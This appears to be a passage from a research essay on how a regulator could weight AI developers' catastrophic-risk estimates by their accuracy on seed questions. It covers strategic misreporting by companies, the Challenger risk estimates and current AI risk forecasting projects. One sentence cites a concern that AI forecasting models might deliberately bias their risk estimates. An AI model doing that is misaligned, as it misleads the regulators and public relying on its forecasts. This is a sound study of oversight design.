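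Progress in many AI capabilities and near-term economic effects were weak questions for this purpose. This is bad news for a regulator, because capability questions are the easiest seeds to run. But it makes sense given what the groups believed. The median skeptic gave a 90% chance that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. They disagreed about what would follow:

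- how long AI would take to go far beyond human abilities in every relevant area
- how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction
- how hard it would be for an advanced AI to kill everyone
- how well society would respond

The concerned and skeptical groups also disagreed about timing. The median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median skeptic expected this by 2450. The groups gave similar chances of severe harm from AI over the next thousand years, 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the skeptics. Severe harm was a much broader category than existential catastrophe and included a large fall in human well-being. Even so, much of the disagreement about this century seems to be about when things go wrong, and results from the next few years may be of little help in judging whether the date is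 closer to 2045 or 2450.

The two sides also wanted different evidence, with the concerned participants' best questions tending to be about alignment research and the skeptics' about lethal technologies and AI systems that harmfully sought power. A regulator that asked only about alignment might learn how worried the concerned developers should be, but give the skeptical ones no reason to reconsider.

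To show how informative the better questions were, the institute gave two examples of equally useful questions, each with a 20% chance of a surprising answer.

| Participant | Estimate now | After the surprising answer | After the expected answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 25% | 6.2% | 29.7% |
| Skeptical | 1% | 3.37% | 0.41% |

In each row, the average of the two possible later estimates, weighted by their probabilities, equals the present one. For the concerned participant, 0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%. This must hold for anyone with consistent beliefs, because a person who expected to become more worried on average should already be more worried. A developer can still state in advance how each answer would change its estimate. The regulator would then know which seeds the developer considers relevant to catastrophe, without assuming that accuracy on all of them matters.

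The institute leaves open how much to trust the 2100 estimate of whichever side turns out to be right about AI in 2030. We can use the skeptic's numbers to estimate how much evidence it would take to change someone's mind. Going from 1% to 3.37% means that the surprising answer was about 3.5 times as likely if a catastrophe was coming as if it wasn't. Moving from B's 0.1% to C's 5% would require evidence of about 53 to 1, which is more than three such surprises, all independent and pointing the same way, each with only a 20% chance of happening.

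## Could developers game the scores?

A developer could game the scores even if accuracy on seed questions carries over to estimates of catastrophic risk. It could answer the seed questions honestly to earn a high weight, then submit a false estimate of catastrophic risk that would count heavily because of that weight. Scoring rules give little protection against this, because nobody can score that estimate in time. A regulator has better defences against manipulation of the seed questions themselves.

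### Honest seeds and a dishonest target

Under a proper scoring rule, experts get their best expected score by answering honestly. Cooke and Goossens wanted such a rule so experts would not "game the system by tilting their assessments to achieve a desired outcome". But the rule scores only the seed questions, whose answers are known. Experts who can't tell seeds from targets have to answer both honestly to score well, but anyone could tell that a question about catastrophe is a target.

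Suppose developer D has a weight of 0.8 and developer E has 0.2, and the regulator blocks any step with a combined risk above 1.5%. D thinks the risk is 1%, and E thinks it is 5%.

| D reports | E reports | Combined estimate | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 1.8% | Blocked |
| 0.1% | 5% | 1.08% | Allowed |
| 0.6% | 5% | 1.48% | Allowed |
| 0.1% | 7.5% | 1.58% | Blocked |

D can get the regulator to allow the step by reporting 0.1%, though 0.6% would also be enough. D might not see this as cheating, since it honestly believes the risk is below the limit and that E is wrong. The lie works because D's good record gives its estimate more weight. Under equal weights, reporting 0.1% would only lower the combined estimate from 3% to 2.55%, and the regulator would still block the step.

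Exaggerating a risk is even more effective than understating it. If D reports zero, the combined estimate is still at least 1% because E's answer contributes that much. E has only a quarter of D's weight, but it can block any step by reporting more than 7.5%. A company could do this to hold back a rival, and if the regulator blocked the step, nobody would find out whether the estimate was too high.

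### Paying for honesty

Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, analysed forecasters who have a stake in the decision their forecasts inform. In his example, a mayor will hold a ceremony in the park unless rain is likely, in which case she will rent a banquet hall. The weather forecaster is related to the hall's owner and benefits if she rents it. Boutilier proposes cancelling the forecaster's stake and adding an ordinary proper score. If the rental is worth $500 to the forecaster, the mayor could pay the forecaster $500 whenever she chooses the park. The forecaster would then gain nothing by influencing her choice, and the score would reward accuracy.

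A regulator that copied this would have to pay a developer the full value of every step it blocked, or charge the full value of every step it allowed. Paying would reward companies for proposing dangerous steps. The regulator would also need to know what a step was worth to the company, and the company has a reason to misstate it. Boutilier shows that honesty isn't guaranteed when the stake is uncertain, although limits on the uncertainty limit how much a forecaster can gain by lying.

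Raising the reward for accuracy wouldn't work either. Under the squared penalty, a lie raises the forecaster's expected penalty by (report − belief)². If D reports 0.1% instead of 1%, the increase is 0.009², or 0.000081. If permission is worth $1 billion to D, the regulator would have to multiply the penalty by about $12 trillion to make the lie unprofitable. With a logarithmic score scaled to deter the same lie, D would still owe about $490 billion if the catastrophe happened, and the catastrophe might leave nobody to collect it.

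Scoring also requires the regulator to allow the step, since otherwise nobody learns what it would have led to. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) notes that if the decision always follows the forecasts, no scoring rule can guarantee honesty in every case. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2023) explains that the usual solution is to choose partly at random, so that every option has some chance of being tried. A regulator can't do this, because it would occasionally have to allow a step it considers too dangerous.

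### Scoring developers against other people's judgments

Wang and Pfeiffer propose scoring forecasts against a proxy, something observable that correlates with the unknown answer. For example, the regulator could commission a confidential safety review and score developers on how well they predict its verdict. The regulator would get the scores immediately and never have to allow a dangerous step.

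A simple verdict of "safe" or "dangerous" would hardly distinguish between small risk estimates. In Wang and Pfeiffer's simulations, each private signal is right two thirds of the time. If the review were equally reliable, a developer that put the risk at 1% should predict a 33.7% chance of a "dangerous" verdict, and one that put it at 0.1% should predict 33.4%, so the two would get almost the same score.

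Developers could instead predict the reviewers' probability of catastrophe. This would separate the answers better, but it would reward developers for knowing what the reviewers think. If a company had evidence of danger that the reviewers hadn't seen, it would score best by ignoring that evidence. D could also predict the reviewers' estimate perfectly and still submit 0.1% as its own. The regulator could prevent this by using only the predictions, but then it might as well ask the reviewers directly.

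Without an independent review, the regulator could reward developers for agreeing with each other, but then they could all say 0.1%. Wang and Pfeiffer describe a method that penalises blind agreement by comparing people's answers across several similar tasks. The method requires that the people being scored don't collude, which is hard to ensure among a few companies that all want permission to proceed.

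### Competing for influence

A developer may be able to gain influence by answering dishonestly, even on the seed questions. Its influence depends on its share of the total weight, whereas Cooke's proof concerns the score before the analyst divides it by the total. *No-Regret and Incentive-Compatible Online Learning* (Freeman, Pennock and colleagues, 2020) shows that this division can reward dishonesty in methods that update experts' weights after each event. Suppose one expert thinks an event is 50% likely, and two others give it no chance. If the event happens, the others lose weight, so a good score earns the first expert a larger share than it would otherwise. The first expert therefore does best by reporting a probability above 50%. If everyone starts with a weight of 1 and loses an amount equal to half their squared error, the best report is about 53%.

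Freeman and colleagues have a method that removes this small distortion. It changes each expert's weight according to how the expert's error compares with the weighted average error. In tests on forecasts from the website FiveThirtyEight, it did almost as well as a standard method. But they prove that honesty is best only for experts who care about their influence in the next round, not for those who plan further ahead.

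The temptation to misreport is much stronger when only the winner counts. Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007), in *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters*, found that forecasters who want to beat a rival should typically exaggerate towards zero or one. Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, give an example in which one forecaster thinks an event is 80% likely and a rival says 90%. Reporting 80% would win only if the event doesn't happen, which the first forecaster thinks is 20% likely. Reporting 95% would win if the event happens, which raises the forecaster's expected chance of winning to 80%.

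Real contestants do this. Andrew Landgraf, who won a 2017 contest to forecast US college basketball games, said he had modelled his competitors' likely entries as well as the games. He then looked for the entry with the best chance of finishing in the top five.

Rare events make the problem worse. Someone who thinks a disaster has a 1% chance can report zero and beat an honest rival with the same belief 99% of the time. In the classical model, the heavy penalty for misses discourages developers from making their ranges too narrow. But in a third of the Delft studies, one expert received all the weight, so a developer that expected to come second would have little to lose by gambling on narrow ranges.

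Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest with a fixed rule for picking the winner can always make honesty strictly the best choice. Their solution is a lottery in which better forecasters have a better chance of winning. A regulator could use those chances as weights without holding the lottery. This would remove the incentive to exaggerate, but the weights could be nearly equal. For example, three developers with average scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.8 out of 1 would get weights of 36.7%, 31.7% and 31.7%.

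The regulator could also correct for exaggeration afterwards. Lichtendahl and Winkler point out that exaggeration can make well-calibrated forecasters look overconfident, but that a decision maker can adjust for it. To do this, the regulator would need to know how much each company cared about winning.

### Changing the answers

Developers can also make their forecasts come true. Suppose a seed question asks for the highest capability score of any public model on 30 June. A developer whose new model would push the answer above the range it forecast can wait until 1 July to release the model. In the earlier example, a single answer nearly halved developer A's weight.

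A developer could delay an incident report until after the question's deadline. Worse, one that had forecast many incidents could improve its score by being careless. *Designing Markets for Daily Deals* (2013) mentions research on "principal-aligned" scoring rules, which encourage only actions that benefit whoever runs the scheme. A regulator could get a similar effect by fining developers more for each incident than they could gain from a better score.

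To stop developers from timing their releases to improve their scores, outside testers could measure each developer's best model on a fixed date, whether or not the developer had released it. Developers could also forecast their rivals' results, which they don't control. But a developer that knew a rival's forecast could time its own release to make that forecast wrong, so the regulator would have to keep all forecasts secret until the results were known. Two developers could still share their plans to improve each other's scores.

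Asking developers about their rivals also reduces the advantage of private data. Otherwise, a developer could use its private data to gain enough weight to get its next model approved.

### Choosing the questions

A developer may find it safer to lobby over the choice of seed questions than to manipulate the answers, because it can present the lobbying as technical advice. Suppose its 90% ranges contain the true value 80% of the time for benchmark scores and 60% of the time for incidents. It should then expect two misses on ten benchmark questions and four on ten incident questions. If the misses were split evenly between high and low, its calibration score would be 0.83 on the benchmark questions and 0.10 on the incident questions. The developer could argue for benchmark questions by pointing out, truthfully, that benchmarks are easier to measure.

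A third party could write a large bank of questions and draw the seed questions at random after the developers had commented on it. Lobbying for any single question would then achieve little. Developers could still lobby over how many questions to include on each subject, so the third party should fix those numbers before seeing any forecasts. The third party would also have to be independent, because an evaluator that needs access to the developers' models, or their permission to publish, has a reason not to upset them.

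### Sincere optimism at NASA

A developer can also give a badly wrong estimate without trying to deceive anyone. The physicist Richard Feynman found enormous disagreement about risk when he helped investigate the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Feynman, in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, reports that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew ranged from about 1 in 100 among working engineers to 1 in 100,000 among managers. At the managers' rate, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one. Estimates for the main engines alone varied at least as much:

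| Who | Chance of engines causing a mission failure |
|---|---|
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |
| Engineers at Rocketdyne, which made the engines | 1 in 10,000 |
| Engineers at NASA's Marshall centre | 1 in 300 |
| Independent engineer advising NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |

Jones reports in *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis* that the shuttle eventually flew 133 successful missions and had two fatal failures. If the managers had been right, the chance of at least two losses in 135 flights would have been about one in a million. At the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100, it would have been 39%. But the 24 flights before Challenger was lost were all safe, which was about 1.3 times as likely under the managers' estimate as under the engineers'. A regulator that scored both groups on those 24 flights would have given the managers slightly more credit.

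The engineers were probably too optimistic as well. A NASA analysis made with hindsight put the risk on the first flight at 1 in 12 (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*). Hamlin (2011) found in *Shuttle Risk Progression* that the risk barely improved over the first 25 flights. Benjamin and colleagues estimate that even a detailed analysis just before the Challenger flight would have underestimated the risk by a factor of about five, because it would have missed dangers that only the accidents revealed. Asking the frankest people in an organisation doesn't reveal dangers that nobody there has recognised.

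We don't know whether the managers believed their own number. Feynman thought they might have sincerely believed it, or might have given it to reassure the government and protect their funding. Jones reports that the sociologist Diane Vaughan concluded the accident came from mistakes, not misconduct. A proper scoring rule wouldn't have corrected a sincere belief, because a manager who thought the risk was 1 in 100,000 would have expected the best score from reporting that number.

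Seed questions about the hardware might have exposed the optimism. NASA had designed the engines to last for 55 missions, but had to replace the high-pressure fuel pumps after every three or four missions' worth of use. Forecasts of the pumps' lifespan would have tested people's understanding of the engines within a few flights. But managers who knew the maintenance records could have answered correctly and still considered the shuttle safe.

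### Asking the staff and checking the reasons

Feynman (1987) describes a simpler test. At a meeting at Marshall, he asked three engineers and a manager to write down the chance that the engines would cause a flight to fail. All three engineers wrote about 1 in 200. The manager wrote that he could not quantify it, but when pressed he said 1 in 100,000, which was 500 times lower.

A regulator could run a similar survey of each developer's staff and make the company explain any large gap between the staff's answers and its official estimate. The answers should be anonymous, unlike those in Feynman's meeting. Anthropic was able to single out the staff whose survey answers implied more risk only because it knew who they were.

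Staff can share their employer's bias, though. Rocketdyne's engineers put the engine risk about 33 times lower than Marshall's engineers did. Employees who own shares in an AI company also gain if its next step goes ahead, while a worried employee could report a 90% risk to stop it. Using the median would limit the effect of a few extreme answers, but not of a bias most staff share.

Published reasons can expose poorly supported estimates. One shuttle study found that solid-fuel boosters had historically failed in about 1 in 40 launches, but NASA "decided to assume" a rate of 1 in 1,000 or even 1 in 10,000. Jones recounts that the Air Force criticised the study for disregarding the data and setting risk levels "apparently per sponsor direction". The Air Force could object because there was a long record of rocket launches to compare with the estimate. There is no such record for AI catastrophes,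 and developers redact much of the evidence they have. Cooke and Goossens always record experts' reasoning but publish it only sometimes. A regulator would at least need to see all of the reasoning.

The regulator could also fine a developer whose internal documents contradicted its official estimate. It wouldn't have to wait for a catastrophe to do this, as it might to penalize a developer for being wrong about the risk of one. If a lie was worth $1 billion to the developer and had a 10% chance of being discovered, the fine would have to exceed $10 billion to deter it. The fine would have no effect on a company that sincerely believed a bad estimate.

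Such fines could also lead developers to stop estimating the risk. During the Apollo programme, a NASA analysis put the chance of success below 5%. The agency's administrator felt that "the numbers could do irreparable harm" and ended the risk assessments. To prevent developers from doing the same, a regulator would have to require them to produce internal estimates on a fixed schedule and keep the records.

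## How would a scoring scheme for developers be run, and what are the alternatives?

A regulator could adapt the procedure Cooke's group uses for expert panels and run it with existing organisations, though none of them has announced such a scheme. The hardest choice is what to do when the only developer giving a warning scores badly. Recent studies of AI risk avoid this choice by giving all their experts equal weight.

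### Who speaks for a company

Executives sign a company's official estimate, so the regulator can compare it with internal documents and hold the company responsible for it. But they may not be the people who answer the seed questions. A company could hire excellent forecasters to earn a high weight, then let its executives choose the probability of catastrophe.

To prevent this, the same people should answer both kinds of question. The regulator could pick eight employees at random from those who work on a company's most capable models and question them separately. It would pool their answers with equal weights and treat the result as the company's forecast, so a company wouldn't gain influence by having more staff. The company would still publish an official estimate for comparison.

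The regulator should never tell a company which employee gave which answer, because the company could punish a worried employee. Cooke and Goossens say a client who asks who gave the "crazy assessments" owns the data and can have the name, but should first consider whether knowing it would help. Their clients, however, don't usually employ the experts.

### Writing the questions and agreeing on the rule

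A third party draws about 20 seed questions at random from its question bank. Later, someone who hasn't seen the forecasts settles each answer using the source named in the question.

Before finalising the questions, Cooke and Goossens test them on one expert. A small study that skips this step risks losing answers it needs. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) asked cybersecurity experts how likely a criminal group would be to create working malware with the help of AI models of different abilities. Only seven experts answered every question, and the researchers excluded the answers of two who had misread what they were asked. Participants also wanted to know what defences the victim had, and whether the AI could solve a given task every time or only once.

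Language models can do some of this checking cheaply. Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, gave panels of simulated experts the questions from earlier human studies. One question was meant to ask how much victims pay when they pay a ransom. The briefing said that 30% of victims pay a ransom, and that the victims who pay give $550,000. Four of the five simulated experts on each panel misread the question and started from the product of these numbers, $165,000. After Lorenz and Fritz clarified the wording, one panel came within 6% of the human experts' median. If a company's staff misread a seed question in the same way, the mistake would look like poor calibration.

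The developers then agree to the rule before anyone answers. It should cover how scores become weights, what happens if a company leaves questions blank, and what the regulator will do if everyone scores badly. Before agreeing, each company could try the rule on invented answers, including some that would give it no weight. A company that can't accept getting no weight should object at this point.

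### Training, answering and checking

In a typical Delft study, the experts meet to discuss the issues, practise on about five seed questions and learn how the scoring works. The analyst then questions them one at a time. Cooke and Goossens limit each session to half a day and find that experts tire after two hours. They also advise against requiring everyone to be in the same place, because one cancellation could disrupt the study. AI companies could train their staff separately, which would also make it harder for rivals to coordinate their answers.

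Some employees will protest that they don't know the answer. Cooke and Goossens tell such experts that nobody knows it, and that anyone very uncertain should give a very wide range.

The third party keeps the developers' answers secret until it can settle the seed questions, perhaps six months later. By then, the developers' estimates of catastrophe may be out of date. Developers should be able to revise these estimates, but only before they learn their scores, because a company that knew its exact weight could work out what to report to get the decision it wanted.

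After calculating the weights, the analyst leaves out each seed and each developer, one at a time, and recalculates the result. With 20 seeds and six developers, this takes 26 recalculations. These should include developers with no weight, because leaving one out can change the result. In the study of office rents, leaving out the second-best portfolio manager, who had no weight, let the third-best share the weight and raised the combined score from 0.28 to 0.51.

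If leaving out a single seed question would reverse the regulator's decision, the weights are too fragile to rely on, and the rule could require equal weights instead. The regulator should then publish the seed questions, their answers, and each company's forecasts and scores. Murray and colleagues published every participant's estimates and reasons under a number instead of a name, but a regulator should keep the reasons confidential because co-workers might recognise an employee's reasoning.

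### If nobody scores well

In one Delft study, four experts on how radioactive material moves through soil answered 31 seed questions, and all four performed very poorly. Their combined distributions did no better, with calibration scores of about 0.0001 under both performance and equal weights. Cooke and Goossens re-examined the seeds and the answers but found no satisfactory explanation. They attributed the result to bad luck and the small number of experts.

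A scheme for AI developers would have about as few participants as the soil study, so it needs a fallback in case the developers fail the test. Equal weights would not have solved the soil study's problem. The regulator could instead use a survey of specialists, but the answer would depend heavily on which survey it chose. The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel gives AI a 0.3% chance of causing a global catastrophe by 2030. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, which surveyed 272 experts, puts the chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years at 10% or more for 18 of 24 types of AI risk. The surveys asked different questions, and neither used experts who had passed the test that the developers failed.

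If every combination fails, the regulator should not accept a low estimate as a reason to allow the step. The developer would need other evidence that the step is safe, such as outside tests of its safeguards.

### Who could run it

METR could measure the answers to many seed questions, but it needs the companies' cooperation. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the monthly expert panel, could write the questions and calculate the scores. The institute also develops ways to encourage truthful long-run forecasts, according to its *About FRI*.

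Another possibility is the auditors that AI companies are about to hire. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The companies have until 31 December to hire outside auditors (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). Standards for the controls and reviews by company boards are due in January.

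Auditors are better suited to checking records than to judging forecasts. They could confirm that the regulator's list of employees was complete, that managers hadn't told staff what to say, and that the official estimate matched internal documents. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the AI auditors. Her firm sells such audits and so has an interest in the answer, but the question is fair, because an auditor that depends on a company for work may hesitate to criticise it. The regulator could reduce this problem by choosing the auditor and charging the company for the audit.

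### Silencing a lone warning

Suppose five developers put the chance of catastrophe at 0.5%, and a sixth, F, puts it at 10%. The regulator blocks any step if the combined estimate is above 1%. Under equal weights, the combined estimate is 2.1% and the regulator blocks the step. If F does badly on the seed questions and gets no weight, the estimate falls to 0.5% and the step goes ahead.

Like Hanea and Nane, Cooke and Goossens reply to such worries that giving an expert zero weight doesn't mean the expert's knowledge has no value, because the other experts have already contributed it. They add that experts with zero weight make the result less vulnerable to the loss of any one expert.

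This is reasonable when the experts have all read the same research. But F may have seen something in its own unreleased models that the other five don't know about. The usual robustness check wouldn't reveal the problem. F had no weight, so leaving it out normally doesn't change the estimate, and the result looks robust.

F could also lose its weight through bad luck. If one of six equally skilled developers received all the weight, as one expert did in a third of the Delft studies, F would have a five-in-six chance of receiving none.

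How much this matters depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Suppose that allowing a step that ends in catastrophe is 99 times as bad as blocking a safe one. If the probability of catastrophe is p, the expected loss is 99p from allowing the step and 1 − p from blocking it, so the regulator should block the step whenever p is above 1%.

Now let q be the probability that F's estimate is right and the other developers' estimate is wrong. The regulator's own estimate is then:

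q × 10% + (1 − q) × 0.5%

This is above 1% whenever q is above 5.3%. To ignore F, the regulator has to be about 95% sure that F is wrong, and a bad result on 20 questions about benchmarks and incidents can't justify that much confidence. If the two mistakes were equally bad, the limit would be 50% and F's warning wouldn't change the decision, whatever weight it was given. Cooke and Goossens's reply is therefore much safer for ordinary decisions than for this one.

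### Softer ways to use the scores

The regulator could move every weight halfway towards equal, or guarantee each developer a minimum weight. With six developers, an equal share is 1/6, so moving halfway would raise F's weight from zero to 1/12, as would a minimum of 1/12. A minimum only helps developers at the bottom, whereas moving halfway also corrects for luck in the other weights.

The size of F's weight determines both whether an honest warning counts and how easily a company could block a rival by exaggerating:

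| F's weight | Combined estimate if F says 10% | F can block the step by reporting more than |
|---|---|---|
| 1/6 (equal) | 2.1% | 3.5% |
| 1/12 | 1.3% | 6.5% |
| 1/30 | 0.8% | 15.5% |
| 1/60 | 0.7% | 30.5% |
| 0 | 0.5% | Impossible |

A very small minimum weight is a poor compromise. At 1/60, an honest risk estimate of 10% would not change the regulator's decision, but a company willing to claim 31% could change it. If the regulator wants a minimum, it should be large enough for a believable warning to change the decision.

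Another option is to publish the scores but combine the estimates with equal weights. F's warning would count in full, and everyone could see how accurate F had been. Companies would also gain less from gaming the seeds, although a bad score would still be embarrassing. But officials might use the scores informally, citing F's poor record only when its warning was inconvenient. The agreed rule should therefore say whether the scores may affect the decision.

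*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* suggests that enforcing a limit on risk may call for cautious assumptions and upper-bound estimates, while rougher estimates may be enough to choose between safety measures. The most cautious approach would be to use the highest estimate any developer gave. But then the most pessimistic developer would decide for everyone, instead of the most optimistic one. If each of six developers had an independent 10% chance of wrongly thinking a safe step dangerous, there would be a 47% chance that at least one would block it.

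A better approach is to let a lone warning trigger an investigation. For example, any estimate at least ten times the median could delay the step for 60 days while outside evaluators examine the evidence behind it. The other developers would see as much of this evidence as F could safely share, then give new estimates. This would test Cooke and Goossens's assumption that the others already know what F knows. A company that exaggerated to delay a rival would have to produce evidence, and if it kept exaggerating, evaluators would eventually stop believing it.

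### How AI risk studies combine judgments now

Four recent projects estimate risks from AI by combining several people's or models' judgments, but none gives more weight to experts who have been more accurate. Two of them are Murray and colleagues' malware study and Scalable Delphi. The third, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), breaks an attack into steps and estimates each one. The fourth, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), is a dashboard on which AI models forecast catastrophes every week.

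| Project | Who gives the estimates | Test on known answers | How the project combines them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malware study | Cybersecurity experts | None | Plain average |
| Risk-modelling method | Human and simulated experts | Practice for humans, some tests of the simulated experts | Equal weights |
| Scalable Delphi | Simulated experts | Yes, for whole panels | Average, median or equally weighted pool |
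| AIRO | Four AI models | General forecasting benchmark | Median |

The malware study is an example of what scores might have added. The criminals' chance of success was 25% without AI, and the experts' estimates of their chance with a model that could solve the hardest tasks ranged from about 40% to 65%. The experts worked in two groups, and most of the uncertainty came from a disagreement between them. One group thought that many criminals lack technical skills and would benefit greatly, while the other thought that real malware development is much messier than the self-contained puzzles in the benchmark. The researchers averaged everyone's answers without testing which group better understood how benchmark results translate into real attacks.

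In the risk-modelling method, experts estimate the number of attackers, how often they try, their chance of success at each step and the damage they cause. The experts do some calibration exercises, and experienced forecasters question their reasoning. A computer then repeatedly picks one expert at random, with equal probability, and calculates the total risk from that expert's answers. This avoids mixing different experts' assumptions, but gives a careless expert as much influence as a careful one. Experts can spend up to a month, part-time, on a single type of attack.

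Murray and colleagues also tested one of their reviewers by giving him 12 probabilities with supporting reasons, three of which they had falsified. He objected to all three. A regulator could plant errors in the same way to test whether a company's staff understand the subject, which is harder to judge from their ranges alone. One reviewer is too few to show how well this works.

Lorenz and Fritz come closest to using seed questions. They hid an AI system's result on a hacking benchmark and asked simulated experts to estimate it from the other systems' results. The two leading models they tested were off by an average of 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points, depending on the model and benchmark. Guessing the average of the other results gave errors of 12.3 to 20.0 points. However, the simulated experts' ranges contained the true value only 39% to 80% of the time.

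Lorenz and Fritz warn against treating these as calibrated ranges. If they had been 90% ranges on 20 independent questions, with the misses split evenly between high and low, a panel with 16 hits would have had a calibration score of about 0.6, and a panel with eight hits would have had a score of about one in a million. The classical model could therefore have distinguished good panels from terrible ones, even though all the panels' best guesses were fairly accurate.

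Simulated experts based on the same model are also less varied than they seem, so a panel of five is closer to one expert than to five. In one test, experts with different backgrounds but the same underlying model differed by 2.4 percentage points at first and by only 0.5 after seeing a summary of each other's views. Experts with the same background but different models still differed by 4.4 points.

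Models that were accurate on benchmarks also gave different estimates for the distant future. Lorenz and Fritz used two models to repeat a study of how much melting ice sheets will raise sea levels. For 2050 with strong warming, both models' medians were about 65 millimetres, roughly half the human experts' 120. For 2300, the two medians differed by a factor of 2.6.

AIRO uses language models to estimate the risk of catastrophe directly. At its launch in September 2026, its combined estimate was a 6% chance of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2050, three times the 2% estimate from the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel. The institute chooses AIRO's four models by their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index rather than their forecasting records. It justifies trusting them partly on the grounds that one AI model had matched superforecasters on the institute's forecasting benchmark. That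 benchmark doesn't include catastrophes, so this argument also assumes that accuracy on other questions carries over to them.

OpenAI and Anthropic trained all four of the original forecasting models, and both are companies whose risks AIRO estimates. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* warns about this circularity and about models that might one day deliberately bias their answers.

Taking the median limits the influence of any one model, but it also means that a warning from only one model has little effect. GPT-6 Astra gave the highest estimate for 2050, at 7.5%. If its estimate had been 50%, AIRO's combined estimate would still have been 6%.

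AIRO does ask one question that could be a starting point. In September, its models forecast the best score on the capabilities index for 10 March 2027, with a median of 176. The institute could score that forecast within months and build a record by asking about other near-term results every week.
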